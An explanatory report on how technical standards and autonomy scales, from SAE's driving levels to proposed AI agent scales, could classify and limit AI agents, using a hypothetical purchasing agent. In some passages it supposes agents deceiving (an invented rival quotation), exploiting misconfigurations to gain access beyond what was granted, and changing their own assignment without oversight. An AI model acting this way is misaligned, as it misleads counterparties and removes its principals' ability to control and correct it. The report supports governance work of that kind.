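# Technical standards and autonomy levels for AI agents

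## What a standard can specify about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it choose and carry out actions towards a goal. A chatbot returns text, but an agent built on the same model can also place an order, edit a database or send an email. A technical standard is a published document in which an organisation sets out terms, requirements or methods for others to adopt. Standards for electrical plugs and information security have long existed, and several bodies are now working on standards for agents.

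It is easier to specify which accounts, files and websites an agent can reach than how it goes about its task within those bounds. It is still an open question whether any standard could set limits on how an agent works that somebody could check.

### The parts of an agent

AI agents have no single agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but the working descriptions are similar. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describe an agent as a system that interacts with an environment, receives information and acts by itself to pursue a specified goal. Such an agent typically consists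 of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools.

These parts work in a loop. The model takes in the goal and the latest information and produces text, which may include a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The loop continues until the task ends or the software halts it. Because the software, not the model, acts on a bank account or any other outside system, a company can control a good deal about an agent without changing the model. IMDA lists more components, including written instructions and a memory, and since May 2026 has also counted the controls and the activity log as core parts of the agent.

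For example, a company might tell an office purchasing agent to obtain 200 monitors by Friday at no more than $150 each, from a budget of $30,000, and give it access to the company's supplier accounts and email. Obtaining the monitors is the agent's goal, and the accounts and email are its tools. Because 200 monitors at $150 cost exactly $30,000, a separate delivery charge could put the order over budget even if every monitor met the price limit.

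In the American title, the agencies use "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, whereas AI companies ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order defines SI as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella found both terms still in use on federal websites two months later.

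NIST's centre for this work has also changed its name. In June 2025, the government announced that it would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under that name, the centre launched a programme for agent standards in February 2026 with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. By October, its documents called it CAISSI, as in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report uses "AI" from here on, except in titles.

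### Autonomy, capability and access

A standard has to distinguish between an agent's autonomy, capability and access, which people often confuse. Autonomy is the extent to which someone has set up the agent to act without human involvement. Capability is how well the agent performs at the tasks it attempts, which developers usually measure with benchmarks. Access is which systems and data the agent can reach and what it can do with them.

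Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from capability and from the environment in which the agent runs. They describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background, processing large volumes of sums with no supervision. Its access is very narrow and its autonomy high. Another agent might have many tools and still stop regularly for a person's feedback. (Feng and colleagues use the word "agency" for roughly what access means here, and IMDA's term is "action-space".)

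The purchasing agent can vary in the same ways. If the company requires a person to approve each email, the agent's autonomy falls, but its model and accounts stay the same. Switching to a stronger model raises its capability. Giving it read-only log-ins reduces its access, because it can then look up prices but not place orders. Instructions matter too. IMDA points out that an agent following a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one told to use its own judgment.

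In practice the separation can fail, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way into systems that nobody meant to open to it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to design their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An agent's actual access can therefore exceed the access it was granted, and the gap may widen as models improve.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international vocabulary for the field, reserves "autonomy" for a system that can modify its own intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that only runs without a person, under specified conditions, is "automated". By that definition, the purchasing agent could buy monitors unattended for a year and have no autonomy, as long as it could not change its assignment. A contract that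 demanded "an agent without autonomy" would therefore permit this agent under ISO/IEC's definition but forbid it under Feng and colleagues'. The rest of this report uses Feng and colleagues' definition because it is more useful for setting levels.

### Four kinds of standard

That clash is a problem for a vocabulary standard, which defines terms. An assessor can use one to check whether a contract or another standard uses the defined terms consistently, but can check very little about an agent with it. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough that it arguably covers a thermostat. The breadth does little harm in a document meant to help people write other standards, but no one could use the definition to pass or fail an AI purchasing agent.

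A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's processes. ISO 9001 does this for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 does it for AI. An assessor would read records and interview staff to find out how the company weighed the risks before letting an agent pay suppliers, who is responsible for the agent, and what happens after a mistake. A company could do all of this well and still have an agent that makes mistakes, such as buying the wrong monitors.

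A product requirement states a property that the agent itself must have, such as "the agent shall not commit more than the authorised budget", so the assessor examines the agent. The international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has a project of roughly this type in its TS 22440 series on functional safety, which concerns whether the parts of a system that keep it safe work correctly when they are needed. The committee planned to ballot the series within a year and publish it within three years (*SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025).

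A test method specifies how to measure something, but not what result is acceptable. For the purchasing agent, it might specify how many simulated purchases to run, how the simulated suppliers behave, and what counts as a breach of the budget. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) belongs to a planned family of such documents. A product requirement supplies the pass mark for the test. Without a test method, two assessors could examine the same agent differently and disagree about whether it meets the requirement.

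Little of this is specifically about agents yet. SC 42 counted 40 published projects and 61 active ones in its 2025 plan. One of its working groups listed AI agents only as an area where it would look for potential projects over the following three years, and another planned to look at data management for agentic AI within twelve months. This timetable is slow, given how much agents have changed since the committee wrote the plan.

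### Who checks, and who can compel

NIST's *Conformity Assessment* reproduces the ISO/IEC 17000 definition of conformity assessment, "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", with a note that the result can be negative. The word "specified" matters because an assessor can check whether an agent meets the requirement "no order above $30,000" but can hardly check whether it "buys responsibly".

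Conformity assessment covers several activities. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, testing determines a product's characteristics, usually in a laboratory, and inspection is a regular check against set criteria, as with fire extinguishers. Certification is written assurance from an independent body. ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that wants a certificate has to hire an outside certification body. Accreditation is a check on whether certifiers and laboratories are competent.

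Who does the checking also matters. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a laboratory that tests a sample of toys for heavy metals. The laboratory is a third party because it belongs to neither the manufacturer nor the buyer. If the manufacturer tested its own toys, it would be the first party, and the buyer would be the second. For the purchasing agent, the first party is the firm that sells it, which knows the agent best but also has the most to gain from a pass. The second party is the company that wants the monitors.

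Whether anyone has to meet these requirements depends on whether they come from a voluntary standard, a contract, official guidance or law. A voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it, although a contract can make it an obligation. For example, the company could refuse to buy an agent from any vendor without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Official guidance is advice from a government body. Courts or insurers may take it into account, but ignoring it is not in itself an offence. NIST, NSA and CISA call their ten key practices voluntary and address them mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and legislators can write a standard into it.

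The main bodies differ in which of these they produce:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the two worldwide standards organisations, ISO and IEC, with 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies in its 2025 count.
- NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
- CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations with a joint AI committee, JTC 21, to which DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* assigns the European side of an amendment to ISO/IEC's vocabulary.
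- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and its standards arm, ITU-T, appears among the liaison organisations of ISO/IEC JTC 1.
- OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security.

### Three kinds of limit

The company that wants monitors can limit its agent in three ways, and they are not equally easy to standardise.

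A standard can set limits on what an agent can access. It might require that the agent have log-ins for only four approved suppliers, a payment account capped at $30,000, and a mail server that refuses messages to anyone other than those suppliers. These limits hold whatever text the model produces, provided the software has no flaws that let the agent bypass them. An assessor can test the payment cap, for example, by trying to spend $30,001.

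A standard can also specify when the agent must ask a person for approval. IMDA gives the example of payments above a predefined amount. The software can hold a payment until a named manager approves it, so this requirement can also be tested. The test cannot establish whether the manager reads the order before approving it. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists guidance on human oversight of AI systems in SC 42's programme.

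The remaining limit is on how the agent pursues its goal. Suppose that on Wednesday a supplier offers all 200 monitors at $140 each, for delivery on Thursday. The agent could accept, spend $28,000 and stop. It could also write to a dozen more suppliers to look for a price of $135, or invent a rival quotation to push the price down. It could reserve stock with three suppliers in case one delivers late, then cancel two of the reservations on Friday, or it could spend the remaining $2,000 on 14 extra monitors. All of these options use only the accounts and email the company provided and stay within the price limit and the budget.

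Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Maximising means continuing to search or act for as long as a better result, as measured by the goal, remains possible. The agent that takes the $140 offer and stops is satisficing, though the theory of such agents has its own difficulties. Many companies would want the agent to keep negotiating, and a standard would have to serve both them and the company that just wants its monitors with little effort.

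Some limits on pursuit can be turned into limits on access with a little work. For example, an ordering system can enforce a limit of 200 monitors by refusing to order the 201st. But a mail server has no setting that can detect an invented quotation, and taking away the agent's email would also prevent honest negotiation. A guardrail, meaning software that monitors and constrains what the agent does, could compare each outgoing message with the quotations on file. It would sometimes be wrong, so a standard that relied on it would have to state the error rate it allows.

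NIST, NSA and CISA treat limiting an agent's access and instructing it as separate practices. The first restricts the agent to the access its intended tasks require, following the long-established security principle of least privilege. The second gives the agent instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and any bounds or rules of engagement. Of the ten technical controls they list, the one on instructions is the only one for which they cite no existing cybersecurity guidance. It also covers only what the operator writes down, so an assessor can confirm that the instructions exist without confirming that the agent follows them.

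The same agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's limits on task scope or its safeguards for human oversight, and they count implicit policies among those limits. An invented quotation might well qualify, even if the company had no written rule against it. But an implicit policy only helps someone judge afterwards that the agent went too far, while someone assessing the agent before purchase needs a written rule.

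## How the levels of driving automation work

Engineers were grading how much a machine does without a person long before AI agents existed, and they have taken this furthest with cars. The car industry has a scale of six levels, and a binding regulation now sets speeds and times for one kind of system on it. Some scales that researchers have proposed for AI agents borrow from the car scale.

### Ten levels, then four functions

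Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A computer can take over part of the operator's work, and they graded how much on a ten-level scale. Later authors usually quote a simplified version:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
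3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The office purchasing agent would be at level 5 if it waited for a manager's approval before each order, and at level 6 if it gave the manager an hour to object. But the scale measures different things at different levels: first who chooses, then who gives permission, and from level 7 to level 9 only what the person is told afterwards. An agent that collects quotations unasked but never pays without approval has no obvious place on it.

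*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Under this model, an AI purchasing agent could gather and compare quotations without help, recommend a supplier, and leave the payment to a person.

Some evidence suggests that it matters which function the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and machine in different ways and occasional automation failures. While the automation worked, people performed best when it carried out the actions, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Performance was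 also worse when the person and machine generated options together than when either did so alone. This was a laboratory task, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but a single number for how automated the task was would not have shown these differences.

### Five questions about a car

The scale for cars again uses a single number, but ties it to one well-defined task. It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, first published the document in 2014, largely adopting levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a sixth. SAE wrote the current edition jointly with ISO, which has marked its own version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

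J3016 is a vocabulary standard and imposes no requirements. SAE warns against calling a car "non-compliant" or "unsafe" because of its level. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview about the new edition, compares J3016 to a constitution, with other SAE groups writing consistent definitions for narrower areas.

The task is what SAE calls the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It leaves out deciding whether, when and where to travel. Five questions then determine the level of a feature:

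- Does the system steer or control speed?
- Does it do both at once?
- Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there?
- Does it also take over when something fails or when it reaches the limits of its design?
- Does it work only under certain conditions?

The system has to perform its part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control does not count either, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic.

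| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over on failure | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
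| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Taking over means either driving on or bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. A Level 3 system asks a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to reach that condition by itself, even if everyone in the car is asleep.

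The operating domain, which SAE calls the operational design domain, is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and on prescribed roads. Because the level means little without the domain, SAE requires both to describe a feature accurately from Level 1 to Level 4.

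### Classifying two systems

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and controls speed at the same time, so it is at least Level 2. It also detects and responds to other cars and traffic lights, but Tesla tells the driver to supervise throughout and intervene when necessary. It is therefore no higher than Level 2, because the driver is needed to complete the task of watching the road and responding to it. A separate United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems also places systems that support a driver in this way at Level 2.

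According to SAE, a level is assigned rather than measured. It expresses the manufacturer's design intent, and no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A system's level would therefore stay the same even if the person never touched the wheel during a drive. Similarly, a prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 system even while a test driver watches the road. Two cars could drive down the same street in the same way, each with someone ready to brake, and have different levels.

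Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021, is a Level 3 automated lane keeping system limited to motorways. It steers, controls speed and monitors the road, so the driver may look away. When it reaches its limits, it alerts the driver to take over, and if nobody responds, it stops the car. SAE allows Level 3 features to stop the car by themselves in some circumstances. Drive Pilot is not Level 4 because it requires an available driver for as long as it is on, whereas a Level 4 system never needs anyone to respond.

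### How a level became enforceable

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for such systems. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which first came into force in January 2021. A manufacturer submits a vehicle to a technical service for testing, and the approval authority decides whether to approve that type of vehicle. The regulation sets requirements for what the system does, so nobody has to prove that the system is Level 3.

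The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice confined them to traffic jams. WP.29's *UN R157* (2022), a proposal that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted in June 2022, raised the limit to 130 km/h. Under the resulting text, in force since 4 January 2023, a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. It may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate oncoming traffic.

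When the system can no longer continue, the handover runs as follows:

1. The system issues a "transition demand", a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It also switches off any film or game on the car's own screens.
2. It keeps driving. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning.
3. If the driver has not taken over, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
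4. It brings the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver cannot switch the system back on until the engine has been restarted.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and needs about another 160 metres to stop at that rate of braking. When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must therefore request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

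The regulation also turns parts of "drive safely" into arithmetic. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead, holds its speed, and has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, satisfies

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. A car braking at 6 m/s² closes a distance of *v*²/(2 × 6) before it matches the slower car's speed. Dividing by *v* turns that distance into a time, and the extra 0.35 seconds leaves room for a reaction. With a difference of 36 km/h (10 m/s), the threshold is about 1.2 seconds.

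No list of formulas covers every situation on a motorway. Where none applies, the regulation requires the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and an annex offers models of such a driver as guidance. This standard is much vaguer than a formula, but an assessor has a good idea of what careful driving looks like.

### Objections to the levels

SAE calls its levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, nominal, meaning that they are labels. They still have an order, because each step hands more of the driving task to the machine or lifts a restriction on it, and J3016 itself describes "a step-wise progression through the levels". A buyer can therefore correctly assume that Level 4 requires less of the driver than Level 3. People also tend to read a higher level as better, but a Level 4 system is not necessarily safer or more advanced than a Level 3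 one. SAE points out that driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks, where the engineering is far easier than for a Level 3 car on an open road in bad weather.

A more serious objection to Level 3 is that it relies on a person who has stopped watching. This concern predates the scale. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator, who is left to handle the abnormal conditions. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a flight-simulation study with 12 professional pilots, similarly concluded that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when others still hold them responsible for the result.

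In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. They put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them either to monitor the automated driving or to read. When the car asked them to take over in non-emergency conditions, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Reading added roughly a second and a half to the median. Some of the slow responses probably came from people who saw no reason to rush. Even so, the spread is a bigger problem for a designer than the median, because a time limit that suits most drivers will still be too short for some. Drivers may also take the wheel before they have understood the traffic.

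SAE replies that Level 3 requires a person to be receptive but not to monitor, just as someone can notice a ringing telephone without having watched it. This distinction works in theory, but J3016 still classes a driver who falls asleep at Level 3 as the "fallback-ready user", because it assigns roles based on the system's design rather than on what people do.

Regulation No. 157 handles this better because its rules allow for drivers who sometimes fail. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of attention, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. If a manufacturer used all of these intervals in full, a car at 130 km/h could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres, between the driver's last sign of attention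 and the start of the emergency stop. The car is still driving itself during that time, so safety depends on whether the system can keep driving after it issues the transition demand.

A third complaint is that marketing names can mislead. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" suggests Level 5 to anyone who overlooks the word in brackets. SAE advises against "self-driving" because people use it for anything from partial assistance to a car with nobody inside. It also avoids "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves. ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary restricts the term "autonomy" on similar grounds. SAE's recommended alternative, "Level 2 driving automation system-equipped vehicle", is unlikely to appear in advertisements, and a voluntary vocabulary cannot stop a company from using another name. However, J3016 does give regulators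 and courts fixed definitions to compare with a company's advertising.

### What carries over to software agents

Much of the method would suit the purchasing agent. A standard could define its levels by who does what and require each level to state its operating domain, such as office equipment orders of up to $30,000 from four approved suppliers. It could also require the vendor to say what happens when the agent reaches the edge of that domain, how long it waits for a person, and what it does if nobody answers. These requirements would not ensure that people examine what they approve.

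The last of those requirements fits agents less well than cars. Stopping is nearly always a tolerable fallback for a car. If the purchasing agent stops on Thursday with stock reserved at three suppliers and nothing ordered, the company may owe cancellation fees and still have no monitors. A safe stopping state for an agent depends on the task, and sometimes somebody has to design one, for example by having the agent release its reservations before it halts.

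The larger difference is that a car's task and domain can be written down in advance. Every trip consists of the same few activities, and motorways are similar across countries. The company could list the conditions for buying monitors, but next week it may ask the same agent to organise an office move, which involves leases, removal firms and the staff's home addresses. A domain broad enough to cover everything a general agent might do would hardly restrict it, while a narrow one would need rewriting for each new job.

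J3016 also leaves the choice of destination to people. SAE acknowledges that a fleet of driverless taxis may automate even this choice, but only for purposes that its operator has defined, and the levels do not grade it. The company likewise gives the purchasing agent its main goal, 200 monitors by Friday, but the agent sets smaller goals of its own, such as getting a rival quotation or reserving spare stock. A scale copied from J3016 would record that nobody supervised those choices, but it would not limit them.

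Regulation No. 157 comes closer to doing that. A system may make an ordinary lane change only if it has a reason, such as overtaking a slower vehicle. It must aim not to slow a car approaching in the lane it is entering, and if it can't avoid this, it must not force the other driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². This limits how much the car may hinder other drivers for the sake of its own progress, and testers can check the limit on a track. A rule for purchasing agents could similarly cap cancelled reservations, since a supplier can count them, but invented quotations would still be hard to detect.

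## Placing an AI agent on an autonomy scale

The car industry uses a single scale of automation, but researchers have proposed many for AI agents. An agent can correctly be rated level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another because the scales measure different things.

AI agents are hard to place on an autonomy scale partly because the word "agent" is used in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of definitions and tests, found that researchers and companies apply it to systems with quite different abilities. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, which depends on how little the user has to do. Anthropic defines them as models that direct their own processes and use of tools, which depends on who decides the steps. A payroll program that runs every month without human help fits OpenAI's definition well but Anthropic's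 badly, because its programmers fixed every step.

To compare the scales, suppose the company now uses its purchasing agent for all office supplies, from a $60 box of toner to the 200 monitors. The agent decides how to search for each item, collects quotes and writes to suppliers without asking anyone. A manager approves every order in the strict configuration, but only orders above $5,000 in the loose one.

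### What is left for the user to do

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role that its design leaves to the user. Their examples date from June 2025.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot, an assistant in office software |
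| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise, preferences and feedback | Ways to collect detailed feedback | Google's Gemini Deep Research, which writes reports |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Devin, which writes software |
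| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

(OpenAI's Operator is at level 2, so its user is not an "operator" in this sense.)

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is the hardest to see. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, writing a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 3, it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it chooses a bulleted format and asks the user to confirm. The purchasing agent could likewise ask "Does price or delivery date matter more?" at level 3, or "Shall I order 200 from this supplier at $140?" at level 4. A manager who is asked only the second question has little influence on how the agent searches.

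Both configurations of the purchasing agent are at level 4 because the agent does all the planning and the manager only approves. Feng and colleagues define level 4 so that the user can choose which actions need approval. The strict manager might approve 40 orders a month and the loose one four, but they have the same role, and the amount of involvement has little effect on an agent's level.

It also doesn't account for who wrote the agent's procedure. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes levels that rise as the user provides less input and as the developers write less of the code that determines what happens. On this scale, a purchasing agent that follows a fixed script (search four catalogues, take the lowest price, ask the manager) would rank lower than one that makes its own plan, even if the manager saw identical requests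 from both.

### An older scale based on capability

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an earlier scale in *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) in 2023. Level 0 has no AI, and at levels 1 to 5 the AI is a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent respectively. Feng and colleagues also use "consultant" and "collaborator", but for the person's role, so the AI consults the person at level 3 of their scale, while the person consults the AI at level 2 of the earlier one.

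Morris and colleagues tied these roles to a separate scale of general capability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the scale as starting with "emerging" systems, comparable to an unskilled person, and rising through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to systems that outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues expected greater capability to make more autonomy possible, and associated the full "agent" role with systems at the 99th percentile or beyond. They also noted that using less than the available autonomy might be preferable for some tasks.

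Developers built highly autonomous systems before the capability arrived. Feng and colleagues put two research systems at level 5: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning research. They date from 2023 and 2024, when general systems had reached only the "emerging" stage, according to Morris and colleagues. Voyager could run unattended because its mistakes in Minecraft did no harm. Tying autonomy to capability may still be good advice about when to trust a system to run alone, but it was a poor prediction of when people would do so. The later scales mostly treat the two separately.

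### Autonomy as one rating among four

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels to agents in general. At A.0 the system can do only what its principal (whoever directs it) dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most of its tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it acts without oversight.

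This scale places the two purchasing configurations at different levels. The strict one is A.3 because the agent needs input for every critical decision. The loose one is A.4, with orders of up to $5,000 as the "certain circumstances".

Autonomy is one of four ratings in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an agentic profile. Generality (G.0 to G.5) is the range of tasks an agent can handle. Goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5) runs from no goal, through single goals and goals that the agent breaks into subgoals, to agents that generate their own goals without limit.

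Efficacy (E.0 to E.5) is the agent's power to affect the world. A matrix of the agent's impact and its environment determines the rating. An agent that only observes gets E.0 in any environment. An agent with constrained impact in a simulated environment gets E.1, and the rating rises by one if the impact is intermediate and by two if it is comprehensive. It also rises by one if the environment is "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the real world only through people who act on its output, and by two if it is physical, meaning that the agent handles objects itself, so only an agent with comprehensive impact in a physical environment reaches E.5.

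"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" rates agents on autonomy (A), efficacy (E), goal complexity (GC) and generality (G), and its examples make a good case for using more than one number. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which can operate a web browser, both get A.3, so a regulator who saw only the autonomy rating would treat them as equals. But AlphaGo gets E.1, GC.2 and G.1, because it can affect nothing outside its game, while Claude gets E.3, GC.4 and G.3. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4 and E.4 but only G.2.

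The ratings depend heavily on judgment. AlphaGo gets A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical faults, but someone else could argue for A.4 because it plays every move unaided in the only circumstances it was built for. The purchasing agent's environment is also hard to classify, as it will be for most business agents. When the agent pays a supplier $4,000 under the loose configuration, no person acts on its behalf, so the environment is not really mediated, but the agent does not handle any objects either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude, which they describe as working mainly in a mediated environment while being able to act more directly through other software.

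### Systems that can change their own goals

ISO/IEC's vocabulary also has a scale, which runs from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional, high and full automation to autonomy. A fully automated system completes its entire mission without outside help, but the vocabulary reserves "autonomy" for systems that can also change their own goal or domain of use. It calls systems below that level "heteronomous", meaning that they are constrained by external intervention, control or oversight.

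At each step up to full automation, people hand over more of the work but still decide what it is for. The last step is different because the agent can change its own assignment. Suppose the purchasing agent learns from an email that the company is about to hire 20 people, and orders 220 monitors. If it can make such a change without anyone overseeing or stopping it, it is autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense, and a limit written for the original assignment may no longer apply.

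How many agents the definition covers depends on how one reads it. Because it refers to what a system is "capable of", an agent could still qualify even if it were instructed never to revise its assignment. It is less clear what counts as a "goal". The purchasing agent routinely sets itself smaller goals, such as getting a second quotation. Nearly every current agent has some autonomy if these count, but few do if only the original assignment counts. bidt's *autonomous systems*, an encyclopaedia entry from a Bavarian research institute, raises the more basic objection that several other definitions of autonomy state explicitly that people set the goals in advance, and that it is unclear how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it.

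Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the problem by rating goal-setting under goal complexity, so a system could be at autonomy level A.5 and still pursue only the goals people gave it. Feng and colleagues do not grade goal-setting. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, agrees with ISO/IEC and describes a fully autonomous agent as one that may generate and revise goals independently.

ISO/IEC's vocabulary only defines terms, so a vendor could sell an agent that rewrites its own goals, placing it at the top of the scale, without breaching any clause. ISO (2025) states the same limitation for ISO 7334, which defines automation and autonomy levels for earth-moving machinery but provides no specifications or requirements for the systems it defines. Rules about intervention have to come from elsewhere. For example, BSI, the British standards body, has a project page for a document on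 the controllability of AI systems, under which designers would consider the exact points where a person or another system must be able to take control. A customer who wanted an outright ban on goal-changing agents would need to write it into a contract.

### Scales for particular kinds of work

Researchers in narrower fields have copied the car scale more closely. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, wanted to clear up the term "data agent", which people were using both for chatbots that answer a single query and for elaborate systems that run whole analyses. They distinguish orchestrating a piece of work, which means choosing the sequence of steps, from executing it, and they also consider who is accountable. If a retailer wants to know why its sales fell in March, their levels work roughly like this:

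- **L0:** An analyst does everything.
- **L1:** The agent writes a database query, which the analyst runs and checks.
- **L2:** The agent runs queries itself and corrects the ones that fail, but the analyst has designed the sequence of steps.
- **L3:** The agent designs the sequence and carries it out, and the analyst supervises.
- **L4:** The agent monitors the data, notices the fall before anyone asks, and investigates it without supervision.
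- **L5:** The agent invents new methods of analysis.

*Data Agents*, a 2026 conference tutorial by Luo, Li and colleagues, described the most advanced research systems as "Proto-L3". These systems could plan work across several stages, but usually with a curated set of tools and data.

The data agent scale uses the same numbers as SAE's, but its top two levels have different meanings. A Level 4 car still goes where its passenger wants, while an L4 data agent finds its own problems to work on. Level 5 for cars removes the restrictions on where and when the system can drive, while L5 for data agents requires a capability, originality. The scale has no level for an agent that works unsupervised on assigned questions and never looks for others, which a company might want, because L4 introduces both unsupervised work and the search for new problems.

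Accountability is also an odd thing to include in an autonomy scale. Zhu and colleagues say that people delegate full responsibility to the agent at L4. But if an agent's faulty analysis leads a retailer to mislead its investors, the investors will hold the retailer responsible, whatever level the vendor assigned to the agent.

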